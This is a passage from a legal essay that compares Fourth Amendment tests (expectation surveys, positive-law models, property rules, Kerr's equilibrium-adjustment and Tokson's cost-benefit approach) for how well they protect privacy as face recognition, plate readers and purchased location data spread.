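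A supporter of surveys can reply that Gorsuch's argument counts against the expectation test as a whole, and that a judge who must apply the test should at least apply it accurately. Gorsuch's example is harder to dismiss. The Pittsburgh study and the plate-reader polls both suggest that the public judges surveillance by its purpose, but whether police conduct is a search does not usually depend on why the officers did it. If a hypothetical survey found that 60 per cent of people accept face recognition for catching murderers and 20 per cent accept it for unpaid fines, a judge still could not tell from those figures whether face recognition is a search.

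It is also odd to let a majority define a right that exists partly to protect people from majorities. Pew found that 28 per cent of Black adults thought police would definitely make more false arrests if they used face recognition widely, compared with 19 per cent of Hispanic adults and 11 per cent of White adults. A national average gives the most weight to White adults, the group with the least to fear. Surveying only the people police watch most would avoid this, but courts would have to decide whom to count, and protection might vary by district.

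The *Carpenter* brief gives supporters a partial answer. It leaves room for normative judgment, citing Blackmun's footnote about people whom the government has conditioned to expect no privacy. It proposes a presumption in favour of privacy when most people expect it, but no presumption against privacy when they do not. If judges treated surveys that way and expectations fell as cameras spread, a defendant would lose the presumption but not necessarily the case.

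Prosecutors would also argue for the reverse presumption, and they could cite polls. Manufacturers already pay for surveys about their own products, and in the briefs and opinions that Scott-Hayward and colleagues read, almost nobody examined how a survey had been done. A judge who accepted "over 90 per cent" from an unnamed survey in a defendant's favour would have little basis for rejecting the finding that 94 per cent expect cameras to help.

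## Rules based on what private people may lawfully do

In *The Positive Law Model of the Fourth Amendment* (2016), the law professors William Baude and James Stern proposed replacing the *Katz* test with one based on positive law, meaning the rules actually in force, such as statutes, regulations and the judge-made law of trespass. Judges would ask whether officials did something that the law forbids private people to do. If a neighbour could not legally do it, an officer who does it to get information has conducted a search and normally needs a warrant. Judges would not need opinion polls, because the result would not depend on what anyone expects.

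### Treating the officer as a neighbour

Under the second part of the test, which Kerr quotes in *Katz as Originalism* before criticising it, officials also conduct a search if they get information by using "special legal powers" that private people lack. No private person can order a phone company to produce a customer's records, so police who do this with a court order have conducted a search. Timothy Carpenter would have won on that ground, without any argument about how much 127 days of location records revealed. The bank customer in *Miller* would also have won, because the government had used subpoenas.

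Baude and Stern defend their test mainly on political grounds, arguing that exempting officials from the rules that bind everyone else is hard to reconcile with equality. They also think the test is clearer than *Katz*, adapts better to different times and places, and makes better use of legislatures, especially when a technology is new. Gorsuch quoted their article twice in his *Carpenter* dissent. William & Mary Law School's *Carpenter v. United States* cites two scholars who thought the article had "pretty clearly shaped" his approach.

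What private people do already matters under the expectation test. *Private Actors in Defining the Fourth Amendment* (2004) points out that someone who has let private people into an area generally cannot object when officials go there too. In *Ciraolo* and *Tuggle*, the courts relied on how common flights and cameras were, but Baude and Stern would ask only whether the law allows the flight or the filming. Under their test, police could use a legal device just as freely whether one person or a hundred million people owned it.

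If protection depends on what private people may lawfully do, the government could not remove it with the television broadcast Blackmun imagined, because announcing that officers will enter homes does not repeal the law of trespass. Tokson offers a similar test as one of two possible replacements for *Katz*, and thinks it would largely remove the risk that protection shrinks as people learn more about surveillance.

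Expectations of privacy can still matter under this approach, because some of the laws that judges would consult depend on them. Baude and Stern include privacy torts among those laws, which let people sue over invasions of privacy. One of these torts, intrusion upon seclusion, depends on whether a reasonable person would find the intrusion highly offensive. Jurors who have lived among face-recognition cameras for twenty years may not be offended by one more. Michigan's drone statute has the same weakness because it repeats the wording of the expectation test.

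### Trash, fields and low flights

In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed police to search trash left out for collection without a warrant. Under the positive-law model, the result would depend on whether a private person may take the bags. D'Onfro and Epps recount in *The Fourth Amendment and General Law* that Iowa's highest court reasoned this way under its state constitution in 2021. The court consulted the law on abandoned property and local rules on trash removal, and ruled against an officer who had searched a suspect's bags. The result might have been different in a town with different rules. The next year, Iowa's legislators passed a statute declaring that trash set out for collection is abandoned and allowing police to search it without a warrant.

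A rule based on what private people may lawfully do would protect people in some places where current law does not. In *Oliver v. United States* (1984), the Court held that officers who walked onto private fields had not conducted a search, although a private person who did the same would have broken the law.

In other cases, people would lose protection. Tokson lists *Kyllo* and *Bond* among the cases in which police conducted a search without violating any other law. Even in 1992, when few people had a thermal camera, the agents in *Kyllo* would have needed no warrant to use one on a house in Oregon, unless a judge decided that pointing one at a neighbour's house was a tort.

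*Ciraolo* and *Riley* would come out the same way, because anyone could legally have flown there. Nobody would need to provide the proof O'Connor required of how often helicopters flew at 400 feet. A drone hovering at 40 feet is a harder case, because the law is unsettled on how high a landowner's rights extend. Tokson expects defendants to raise many such questions about conduct that private citizens rarely sue each other over, so judges would have few precedents to follow.

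A technology's popularity could still affect the result by changing the law. Companies that want to deliver parcels by drone will press regulators to allow low flights over gardens, and each permission they win would also let the police fly there.

### The same cameras in two states

Suppose detectives want to know who visited a union office over the past month. The owners of a café and a pharmacy across the street hand over their camera footage. The detectives run software that measures every face and compares it with photographs from public websites.

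In a state with no law on biometric data, such as face measurements, police do not conduct a search under Baude and Stern's rule when they run face recognition on a donated recording of a public street, because anyone may film the street from their own property, give the recording away and run software on it. This holds even if the footage covers a month and the matches reveal people's politics. Baude and Stern include anti-stalking statutes among the laws that judges should consult, and a private person who followed one union member for a month might violate such a statute. But many of these statutes require that the stalker frighten the victim or intend to, and police who watch in secret might not meet that requirement.

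Adding cameras increases how much the police can collect, but it does not lower the legal standard in this state, because there was never any protection. The detectives would have been just as free to match faces from shop footage when few shops had cameras, but there would have been little footage.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies and individuals to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. None of the visitors gave consent, so a private person who ran the software would have broken the law. Under Baude and Stern's test, the detectives conducted a search when they measured the faces, and even a single match would normally need a warrant. The Act does not cover the footage itself, because it excludes photographs.

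The Act exempts government agencies. Baude and Stern would disregard the exemption because they ask what a private person may do. Under Tokson's version, conduct is a search only if it violates some law or legal duty, and an exempt agency violates none. A judge could therefore treat the same statute as requiring a warrant or as irrelevant, depending on the version of the test adopted.

Baude and Stern's version gives Illinois residents a protection they lack under *Kyllo*, because police need a warrant for the kinds of footage analysis that legislators regulate. But a law on biometric data does not cover software that follows a visitor from camera to camera by a red jacket and a rucksack. The detectives could trace the visitor home that way without a warrant and look up who lives there.

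The spread of cameras could also change Illinois law. If shops and doorbell owners persuaded legislators to drop the consent rule for security cameras, police could match faces without a warrant as soon as the change took effect, even if nobody had mentioned police in the debate. A scandal about shops tracking customers could have the opposite effect in another state.

### Buying what police would otherwise have to demand

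An agency can avoid both parts of Baude and Stern's test by buying data. Buying a dataset that is legally on sale to anyone involves no trespass and requires no official powers, so under the test it is not a search. The FBI would need a warrant to demand the phone records in *Carpenter* but not to buy the same records from a lawful seller.

In March 2026, almost eight years after *Carpenter*, the FBI told the Senate that it was still buying location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). According to the Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*, federal agents can buy phone locations, insurance claims, medical bills, airline passenger records and dating data that reveals sexual orientation. *How Law Enforcement and Intelligence Agencies Are Buying Your Data from Brokers*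 (2023) adds license plate records and data about people's communications, and describes federal agencies buying data to avoid the legal process that would otherwise apply.

Some of this market began as a government project. In the early 2000s, federal money supported Matrix, a system that let police search combined databases. Public concern about privacy led the government to withdraw its funding by 2005, but LexisNexis bought the technology, and the government is now one of its biggest customers. Under the positive-law model, police can use a search tool without a warrant once it moves into private hands, so long as the company may lawfully sell the results to anyone.

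The scale of the buying is only partly public. In September 2026, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies published its first report on their commercial data, including figures on how much sensitive data they buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, points out that this widened the gap in transparency between those agencies and federal law enforcement, which has made no similar disclosure. He wants Congress to require one.

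The Supreme Court has not decided whether buying data can be a search. In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the government used legal process to get the records, so the FBI can argue that a voluntary sale is different. EPIC's *Join Comment Regarding OMB’s Request for Information* argues that agencies use purchases to get around the Fourth Amendment and federal privacy statutes.

The Court's reasoning in *Carpenter* also fits purchased data better than the positive-law model does. EPIC's *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* quotes the intelligence agencies' advisers as concluding that few Americans understand how much commercial data reveals and even fewer can avoid it. Roberts treated that point as a reason for protection, but under the positive-law model it matters only if it leads someone to change the law.

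A supporter of the model can answer that if a dataset is on open sale, people have already lost their privacy. A stalker, an insurer or a foreign government could buy it too, and requiring the FBI to get a warrant would not stop them. A law against selling the data would protect people from all of these buyers, and under the model it would also restrict the police. This is a good argument for such a law, but people have no protection until legislators pass one. Brokers profit from the sales, and the agencies that might otherwise support a ban are among the buyers.

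Federal law already restricts some sellers. Techdirt's *location data* page reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to back the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations. But the phone companies committed that violation, not the people tracking their customers. A judge applying the model would have to decide whether a private buyer would also have broken the law, perhaps by knowingly persuading the company to break it. The rules for phone companies do not generally cover records that phone apps collect.

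Legislators have also tried to restrict government purchases of personal data. The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, but the bill died in the Senate. In *Tell Congress*, the watchdog group POGO was still asking Congress to close the "data broker loophole" in 2026. Montana passed a law in 2025 that bars its police from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain.

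Laws like Montana's bind only the government, which produces an odd result under Baude and Stern's test. A private person may still buy the data, so an officer who buys it illegally has not conducted a search. Under Tokson's version, the purchase would be a search because the officer broke a law. Virginia's limits on plate readers raise the same problem for Baude and Stern. Their test bases constitutional protection on rules that bind everyone, so rules written only for the police add nothing to it.

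### Who writes the private rules

Baude and Stern consider variation between states an advantage because people in different places can choose different rules. That works well enough for trash bags, but it is awkward when officers in one state search a camera network in another. If a Texas officer matches faces recorded in Illinois, a judge has to choose between the two states' laws before deciding whether there was a search.

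Many of the relevant laws also have nothing to do with privacy. Kerr imagines an officer who drives at 80 miles an hour to catch and identify a speeding driver. Private people may not drive that fast, and the officer is trying to get information, so under this rule the chase appears to be a search that presumptively needs a warrant. A defender of the rule could reply that the search would be reasonable without one, but judges would then need a list of exceptions for ordinary police work. Tokson recalls two rulings from before *Katz* that drew an equally arbitrary line. The Court found a violation when a police microphone touched a heating duct in a suspect's house, but not when a microphone picked up speech through a wall without entering the property.

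Kerr also objects that the Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects", while Baude and Stern's test could apply to a violation of any law. Baude replied in *Yes, the Positive Law Model of the Fourth Amendment is Originalist*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, that he and Stern had drawn the model from founding-era law and that better historical evidence could prove them wrong. Even if Kerr is right, that would not settle whether the test would protect people well.

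The more serious worry is that legislators could shrink a constitutional right by passing ordinary statutes. Holding police to the same rules as private people offers some protection, because legislators could not let police wander through gardens without a warrant unless they let everyone do it, including their own neighbours, and voters would object. Tokson would also let courts strike down laws that undermine long-standing protections for the home.

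That defence works better against practices that people hate when their neighbours do them than against devices that people like to own. Voters do not want strangers in their gardens, but millions have bought doorbell cameras, and shops want software that recognises shoplifters. Both groups could lobby to keep these things legal without caring about police powers. Tokson's backstop would not help much, since there is no long-standing protection against identification in the street.

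Legislators can also weaken protection by doing nothing. Tokson notes that interest groups can block laws more easily than others can pass them, and that communications statutes quickly become obsolete. A new surveillance tool is usually legal for everyone when it goes on sale, so under the model police may use it until a law forbids it. He expects legislatures to respond once courts stop regulating surveillance for them, and thinks privacy has unusually broad support, from both liberals and libertarian conservatives. But he warns that people would be substantially underprotected in the early years.

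Tying the Constitution to statutes could make those statutes harder to pass. Kahn Fogel (2018) describes Kerr's conclusion that judges who borrow constitutional standards from legislation risk distorting the legislative process. For example, a police union might ignore a bill about consent for face scans in shops, but it would have a reason to fight the bill if its passage also meant that detectives needed warrants.

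### A minimum, or a national common law

In *The Positive Law Floor*, Re (2016) keeps only the part of the model that protects people. He argues that judges should presume the Fourth Amendment applies if a private person could not lawfully do what the officer did. If the conduct would be lawful for a private person, the question stays open, because government differs from private parties in its abilities, incentives and role in society; a café owner who recognises a customer, for example, cannot arrest them.

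Under Re's approach, the Illinois detectives presumptively conducted a search, while those in the other state would still have to defend their conduct under some further test. Neither the legal spread of private cameras nor the legal sale of location data would therefore settle the matter in favour of the police. But Re's minimum does not supply that further test. If judges go back to the expectation test, the circularity problem returns for everything that private people may lawfully do, which includes most AI surveillance.

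D'Onfro and Epps, whose article appeared in 2023, want judges to draw on "general law" instead, meaning rules and principles common to many jurisdictions that no single one controls. Under their approach, a judge would:

1. decide whether the police conducted a search in the everyday sense of the word;
2. decide whether it affected someone's person, house, papers or effects; and
3. ask whether it would violate the general law on such matters as trespass and privacy.

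If a private person could not lawfully do what the police did, the search is presumptively unlawful unless the police had a warrant. A detective's speeding would not have to count as a search, and face matching could count as one even without a statute.

Illinois's biometric law would be one piece of evidence about the general law, to be weighed against the practice of other states. A single legislature could neither remove protection by rewriting its private law nor create a national rule. D'Onfro and Epps also argue that judges could act where a state's law offers no guidance. They point out that companies increasingly send disputes to private arbitration, so courts have fewer chances to establish what private law requires.

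*The Illusory Promise of General Property Law* distinguishes Baude and Stern's positive-law approach from a version in which the test is whether the conduct would have violated the common law of 1791. The spread of new technology cannot change a rule fixed in that year, but judges in 1791 had no rule about software. D'Onfro and Epps agree with the legal scholar David Sklansky that the old rules were also less clear than their admirers suggest.

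D'Onfro and Epps's own approach lets the law keep developing, which leaves some room for erosion. Judges would consult custom and social practice as well as statutes and past decisions, and D'Onfro and Epps think many results under *Katz* could be justified in the same way. If shops in every state recognised their customers' faces for a generation and nobody successfully sued, a judge could treat that as evidence that the general law permits it, much as Burger treated routine flights in *Ciraolo*. Laws such as Illinois's would be evidence against this, so protection would depend partly on how many states had passed one before the practice became ordinary.

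## Rules based on property

Under the property model, officials conduct a search when they examine a person's own body, house, papers or effects, the four things the Fourth Amendment names. The Supreme Court revived part of this idea in *Jones* in 2012, and Justice Gorsuch has since tried to extend it to data that companies store for their customers. Ownership does not lapse when a surveillance tool becomes common, so the model's protections seem likely to last as AI cameras spread. Those protections are limited, however, because most of what the cameras record does not belong to the people in the pictures.

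### A tracker under a Jeep

*Escaping Fourth Amendment Doctrine After Jones* (Harper, 2012) recounts that the agents who followed Antoine Jones had a warrant to attach a GPS device to his wife's Jeep in the District of Columbia within ten days. They attached it on the eleventh day, in a public car park in Maryland. Over the next four weeks, the device sent back more than 2,000 pages of data. The government conceded that the agents had broken the warrant's terms, but argued that they had never needed a warrant.

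Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected that argument without asking what drivers expect. He held that the agents had conducted a search because they had "physically occupied private property for the purpose of obtaining information". Welty explains in *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking* that a trespass counts as a search only when officials combine it with an attempt to find or learn something. Jones was protected even though he did not own the Jeep, because as its exclusive driver he had the rights of a bailee, someone who holds another person's goods with permission. Scalia added that *Katz* had supplemented the older protection against trespass, not replaced it.

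Under this rule, police who attach a GPS tracker to a suspect's car are conducting a search, however common trackers become. But the spread of technology can also make the trespass unnecessary. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* points out that the majority's test gives little guidance when police can use a mobile phone or a GPS unit that came with the car. Alito had raised similar problems in his concurrence, including the driver who acquires a car after someone has attached a tracker to it. Under Scalia's majority opinion, the expectation test still governs surveillance without a trespass, so the circularity problem returns when police don't need to trespass.

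### A dog on the porch

In 2006, police in Miami received an unverified tip that Joelis Jardines was growing marijuana at home. They took a drug-sniffing dog to his front door and, when it signalled that it smelled drugs, used this to get a warrant. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that using the dog on the porch was itself a search. Scalia reasoned that the porch is part of the home's curtilage, where officers need permission to be. Householders implicitly permit visitors to walk up, knock, wait briefly and leave, but not to bring a trained dog to look for evidence.

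In *Florida v. Jardines*, Florida argued that police had used dogs for centuries, unlike the unfamiliar device in *Kyllo*. Scalia replied that the age of the tool is irrelevant when officers physically intrude. Under his reasoning, it doesn't matter whether a technology is in general public use if police trespass to use it. An officer who steps onto a porch and holds a face-recognition camera to the window has conducted a search, even if every house on the street has the same camera.

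But the implied permission comes from custom, and customs change. If delivery robots routinely filmed every porch they visited, prosecutors could argue that residents now invite recording devices to the door. Scalia's reasoning somewhat weakens that argument, because he tied the permission to the visitor's purpose, and a person who lets a robot deliver a parcel has not invited it to gather evidence.

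### Whose location history was it?

Gorsuch thought Carpenter might have had a property interest in his phone records, but dissented in *Carpenter* because Carpenter had not properly made that argument. Okello Chatrie made that argument first in his brief, and Gorsuch accepted it in a five-step concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie* decision.

He began with the word "effects", which in 1791 seems to have meant almost any kind of personal property, so he did not have to decide whether a digital record is a "paper". He thought the word could cover an electronic diary even though nobody in 1791 could have imagined one, just as free speech covers the internet as well as the town square.

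Gorsuch next looked at Chatrie's agreement with Google, which described Location History as "your information". Chatrie could review, edit and export the data, or delete it from Google's servers, whenever he liked. Google also promised to protect it from unauthorised access and disclosure. Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of rights. Gorsuch found that Chatrie held most of them, including the right to exclude others, which courts treat as the most important.

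The third step was state law. Virginia, where the robbery took place, has a Computer Crimes Act that lists computer data as a form of property. Copying data without authority can be "computer trespass", and the injured person can sue. Texas and Georgia have similar laws, and Gorsuch cited a brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which counted more than half the states as treating digital records as personal property. These laws support his view that data can be property, but they help less in deciding whether this data belonged to Chatrie or to Google, which depends mainly on the agreement.

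Google kept the data on its own servers and could use it for some purposes, so Gorsuch compared it with goods left in another person's care. People still own a car they hand to a valet or a dog they leave with a neighbour. Tenants have Fourth Amendment rights in houses that belong to their landlords, so those rights do not require complete ownership.

Finally, he asked whether anyone had searched Chatrie's property. Searching means looking through something to find something, and officials are responsible when they make a private party do this. On this view, Google conducted a search when it followed police orders to go through the data, and officers conducted another when they examined the results and demanded more.

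### Facts that nobody owns

Alito disputed almost every step, in a part of his dissent that no other justice joined. He imagined Chatrie hiring a travel agency that recommended places to visit and, in return, kept a detailed log of his trips for its own business. For the first century of the Fourth Amendment, a grand jury could have ordered the agency to produce that log, and Chatrie could not have objected. The comparison reflects Google's commercial interest in the data but leaves out the customer's power to delete the log at will, which a travel agency would be unlikely to offer.

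His second argument is a bigger problem for the property model. Even if Chatrie owned the Location History files, Alito wrote, police never received them. Google gave police a spreadsheet summarising where he had been, and nobody "owns" historical facts about their own movements. If Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, police could have asked his proofreader whether he was at the credit union that day.

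However, a proofreader answers from memory, whereas Google had to go through its customers' records to produce the spreadsheet. A closer comparison would be police ordering the proofreader to take the manuscript out of a drawer and look up the date. Gorsuch would call that a search by proxy. This disagreement matters because AI makes it easy to extract facts from a file without handing the file over. If Alito is right, owning a photo library would not stop police from asking the company for only the names of customers who had pictures of a suspect. In that case, ownership would protect people less as the software improved.

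Kagan wrote for the majority that property law is useful evidence but does not decide the case. She reasoned that people's shared sense of what is private draws a good deal on property law, so the two approaches will often agree, which she welcomed. But she quoted *Carpenter* for the principle that privacy interests "do not rise or fall with property rights". Gorsuch pointed out that she had nonetheless described Location History as something users reasonably view as their own. Peikoff (2026), in *The Supreme Court stood up for privacy*, complains that the majority "helped itself to property and contract concepts" while refusing to let them settle anything.

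Supporters of property-based rules disagree about why no other justice joined Gorsuch's property argument in *Chatrie*. Matthew Tokson, in *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (Dorf on Law), calls it almost a perfect case for that argument, since users have unusual control over Location History. He concludes that the other justices saw how uncertain property law is, especially for data. Harper (2026), in *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie*, defends the property approach and thinks its natural allies did not engage with the case. Justice Thomas joined only the part of the dissent arguing that the Court should not have heard the case. In *Carpenter*, Thomas had rejected the customer's claim because the customer did not create or control the records and could not destroy them. Chatrie could at least edit and delete his, so Thomas's vote is weak evidence that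 he rejects the property argument.

### A photo library and a plate database

Suppose police want to know where a woman was last month. She keeps 20,000 photographs in an online library, and the city's license plate readers have photographed her car 60 times. The table applies Gorsuch's questions to both collections, assuming the library's terms resemble Google's in *Chatrie*.

| Gorsuch's question | Her photo library | The city's plate database |
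|---|---|---|
| Does an agreement call the data hers? | Yes | No, she has no agreement with the city |
| Can she edit or delete it? | Yes | No |
| Can she keep others out? | Yes, apart from the uses she has allowed the company | No, the city decides who can search it |
| Did she leave it in someone's care? | Yes | No, the city made the record itself |
| Would police be searching her property? | Yes | No |

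Under a property rule, a person's photographs have strong protection, no matter how often photographs are targeted. The first customer of a photo service has the same claim as the billionth, which is simpler than the government's proposal in *Chatrie* to count how many people had opted in. Police who run face-recognition software across a customer's library are looking through her effects, whether the software is rare or on every phone.

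Under a property rule, the driver has no protection in the plate database. The car is her effect, but a photograph of it is not, and the cameras never touched the car. Her claim would be equally weak whether the city had one camera or ten thousand, and adding up the sightings would not help, since she owns none of them. The aggregation theory concerns what a collection of records reveals, not who owns it. In the Norfolk appeal, the Cato Institute objects that plate readers resemble the general warrants that British officials once used to rummage through homes, and that the district court's rule would permit many other tracking tools. As the institute summarises its brief, neither point depends on drivers owning anything, although in *Chatrie* it had argued for property rights in data.

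The same applies to a face or a way of walking that someone else's camera records from the street. The Amendment protects "persons", and a lawyer could argue that measuring a face examines the person. That argument goes much further than Gorsuch's concurrence, which concerned a record that the customer could control. The woman can object if police search her photo library, but a friend who appears in 300 of the pictures does not own them, and the woman may give them to the police.

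Conclusions that a company draws about its customers fall somewhere in between. Gorsuch evidently did not require the customer to create the record, since Google itself assembled Location History from Wi-Fi, phone and satellite signals. The case for protecting labels that a customer can see and correct is much stronger than the case for protecting a hidden score, as it is under the majority's reasoning. Tokson expects a strict property approach to leave browsing records and biometric data unprotected too.

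Property-based rules therefore protect what people own just as well when cameras become common. But as cameras spread, a growing share of the information about people sits in files that belong to someone else, where these rules do not protect them. A traveller owns the holiday photographs she takes herself, but has no property in the recordings of the same trip made by a hotel, a car park and a neighbour's doorbell.

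### When a company rewrites its terms

Much of Chatrie's claim depended on a document that Google wrote and could revise. Google could replace "your information" with "information we collect", remove the delete button and reserve the right to share records with anyone. Chatrie would then lose several of the property rights that Gorsuch counted. Virginia's statute would still classify the data as property, but it would not make the data his. Customers would probably accept the new terms, as they usually do. A company with 500 million users could therefore quickly change the legal position of all of them, which is more than the government could achieve with the hypothetical television announcement in *Smith v. Maryland*.

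Gorsuch has addressed only the case where a legislature does this. In his *Carpenter* dissent, he wrote that lawmakers cannot declare a house or papers to be someone's property "except to the extent the police wish to search them". A judge could apply the same reasoning to a contract that let the customer keep every right over the data except rights against the police. Gorsuch evidently did not think that Google's existing warning about sharing data with law enforcement cancelled Chatrie's rights, any more than a valet's duty to cooperate with police would transfer ownership of the car.

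A property claim would be harder to make against a company that really kept all the rights to the data. Gorsuch's *Carpenter* dissent contains one possible reply. Someone who finds a lost watch holds it without the owner's agreement, but it still belongs to the owner. Gorsuch suggested that people whom modern life effectively compels to store data with companies might have a similar claim, a kind of involuntary bailment. On that theory, a service's popularity would strengthen its customers' position, as it did in *Carpenter*. But the theory also needs some reason to call the data theirs, and customers who never had any control over a record would struggle to give one.

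Business decisions can also improve people's legal position. When Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in 2025, the data ended up inside phones, which are effects under any definition. Harper reports a bipartisan effort in at least one state to recognise bailments of personal information. This would give customers a claim that did not depend entirely on the company's wording, but it would not help a driver who never handed over any information.

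### Does property law avoid the circle?

Several justices have turned to property because they think it lies outside the Court's own decisions and so cannot be circular. In *Escaping Circularity*, Marinotti (2022) argues that if circularity is a fault, property law shares it so long as courts treat property as a bundle of rights that they or legislators can rearrange. Property law can escape circularity only if courts define property by its core ideas, which are a thing with recognisable boundaries, possession of it and the right to exclude others from it. Marinotti does not decide whether the expectation test is circular or whether property law protects privacy well enough.

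To show the fault, he rewrites the television announcement so that the government tells the nation that property rights no longer include the right to keep police officers out. A court that relied on property alone would then have to let them in, just as a court that relied on expectations would have had to after the original broadcast. Judges can cause the same effect by accident. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court held that a patient did not own cells that researchers had taken from his body. If constitutional protection required ownership, that ruling about medical research could leave people without protection for their own DNA. Someone who does not own cells taken from their body would also struggle to argue that they own a measurement of their face taken from across the street.

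Marinotti explains the alternative by comparing it to multiplication. A child can memorise a table of answers or learn the rule that generates them, but only the rule helps with a problem that is not in the table. The bundle of sticks is like the table, because it lists the rights that courts have recognised without explaining when a new one should exist, while the core ideas are more like the rule. A woman walking through a car park knows not to interfere with the cars, even if she has no idea who owns them, because she can see where each car begins and ends and knows that it is not hers. Young children have similar intuitions about objects, which suggests that governments did not invent these ideas and cannot easily abolish them.

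Legislators also have a practical reason to leave core property concepts alone. Possession affects loans, agency, security for debts and much else, so redefining it to help the police would disrupt ordinary commerce. More isolated rules, such as those on dividing jointly owned property, are easier to manipulate. Scalia wrote in *Jardines* that the property approach "keeps easy cases easy". Marinotti would say instead that the approach works in cases that depend on these core concepts, as *Jones* did.

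This is a persuasive defence of *Jones*, but it gives less support to Gorsuch's approach in *Chatrie*, which Marinotti's article predates. Gorsuch counted how many of the rights that make up ownership were present, a method Marinotti considers circular, although Gorsuch gave special weight to the right to exclude. A location record also has no visible edges, as a car does. Marinotti thinks that boundaries need not be physical, and a password might supply one, but he found no general agreement in American law that data is property. Courts in New York and Arkansas have allowed people to sue over the wrongful taking of electronic data, while a federal court in Wisconsin found no support for such a claim in that state's decisions.

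In a footnote, he describes a kind of circularity in which people give up privacy for convenience and companies then build more intrusive products on the lower expectations. He considers this a significant threat but outside his subject. He also accepts that property law may not help in the same way when police gather electronic information without trespassing.

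## Standards that ask what people should be able to expect

Judges could also decide how much privacy people ought to have, rather than measure how much they expect. Harlan moved in this direction in his dissent in *United States v. White* (1971), a case about an undercover agent who recorded a conversation, when he partly disowned the test he had written four years earlier (Tokson 2019, *The Normative Fourth Amendment*). Many scholars have since called for a normative approach, but Tokson found that few said what judges should ask. Kerr and Tokson each offer an answer, and courts in Canada and Europe have for years applied standards that do not simply follow people's expectations.

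### Restoring an earlier balance

Kerr begins with an imaginary world, "Year Zero", in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Officers may watch people in public and question them, but they need probable cause to make an arrest and ordinarily a warrant to search a house. Kerr claims only that this balance between police power and privacy is stable until new tools arrive, not that it is ideal. His theory, equilibrium-adjustment, is that judges then try to restore the balance, tightening the rules when a tool makes evidence much easier to get and loosening them when a tool makes it much harder.

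The Supreme Court tightened the limits on police use of radio beepers. In *Knotts*, it let officers track one along a road, where they could have followed by car. A year later, in *Karo*, it required a warrant to monitor a beeper inside a home, which officers also needed a warrant to enter. Officers without a warrant therefore have to stop monitoring a beeper when it enters a home. That is an odd rule to follow, but it leaves police with roughly the powers they had before, however many beepers they buy.

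Cars led the Supreme Court to loosen limits on police searches. Before cars, smugglers had to carry contraband or load it on a wagon, which was slow and easy to see. The post office took no parcels over four pounds until 1912. By the end of the 1920s, about 80 per cent of American families had a car, which could hide a load in a locked boot and travel as fast as a train. Bootleggers relied on cars during Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Court let officers search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause. Kerr thinks the need to restore police power explains this rule better than the Court's later claim that drivers expect less privacy because police often stop and search cars. He calls that claim circular, since it relies on the rule it is meant to justify.

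Under Kerr's theory, the spread of police cameras should lead to stricter rules, because each camera adds to what officers can find out. But a police department could argue that encrypted phones and online payments have made crime harder to detect, and that cameras only restore what officers have lost. Christopher Slobogin, the law professor who ran the 1993 survey of police methods, expects Kerr's theory to lead to the same conclusion about large-scale data analysis. Kerr accepts that judges find changes in police power hard to measure, because crime rates and police budgets change too. He claims only that judges try to restore the balance, and takes no position on how often they succeed.

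### Which year counts as normal?

Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that nothing in the theory determines which earlier balance judges should restore. His example is *Kyllo*. In 1791, houses were heated by fires, and anyone on the road could tell from the smoke which part of a house was warm, so a judge restoring the privacy of 1791 might have let police use the thermal imager without a warrant. He also thinks a fixed baseline can protect too little. People who have read George Orwell and seen modern police states may fear the collection of personal data more than the founders did, and a theory that looks backward cannot take account of that.

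Kerr replied in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* that judges can use any time before the technology in question changed things as their reference point, not just 1791. In *Jones*, he noted, Scalia tried to preserve the privacy of 1791, Alito that of the time before computers, and Sotomayor that of the time before the digital age, and all three found that there had been a search. But he conceded that judges can choose different reference points and make different adjustments, so the theory frames the debate without settling it. Earlier rulings on GPS tracking showed this. In 2007, Judge Posner, the critic of circularity, applied the beeper rule to a GPS device on a single suspect's car, leaving open a different rule for mass surveillance. Three years later, in *Maynard*, Judge Ginsburg reached the opposite result.

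The choice of baseline matters a great deal for AI cameras. Suppose a judge in 2035 has to rule on software that predicts where drivers are going. Compared with policing before computers, almost any city-wide tracking looks like a large increase in police power. The software adds much less to policing as it was in 2034, when the city already had plate readers on every main road. Kerr himself observes that past technologies come to look like part of the status quo. The theory prevents gradual erosion of legal limits only if courts adjust for each tool before it becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one.

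Kerr's advice on timing makes that harder. He thinks the Supreme Court should generally wait until a technology and its uses have stabilised, because early rulings are likely to be mistaken. Waiting does no harm if judges later return to the balance that existed before the technology arrived, but video analytics may never stabilise.

Supreme Court decisions since 2011 have been encouraging for Kerr. According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, which describes his later book, he now thinks the Court has adopted equilibrium-adjustment as its method for digital evidence. He cites *Carpenter* and *Riley v. California*, but both cases concerned phones. Mixed rulings on plate readers show that the method's application is much less clear in public places, where police in Year Zero could watch anyone.

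### Weighing harms against benefits

Tokson would have judges compare the costs and benefits of a surveillance practice openly. In the version of the test that Tokson set out in 2016, a judge would ask five questions:

1. How much would police gain from using the practice without a warrant, especially in detecting crimes they would otherwise miss?
2. Could they learn roughly the same thing in a less invasive way, and at what cost?
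3. Would people avoid worthwhile activities for fear of being watched?
4. Would the practice damage personal relationships and private communication?
5. Would it cause stress or other psychological harm?

If the harms of a surveillance practice outweigh its benefits, police would need a warrant. Judges would consider the effects of allowing the practice in general, because a ruling on one suspect applies to everyone in the court's territory.

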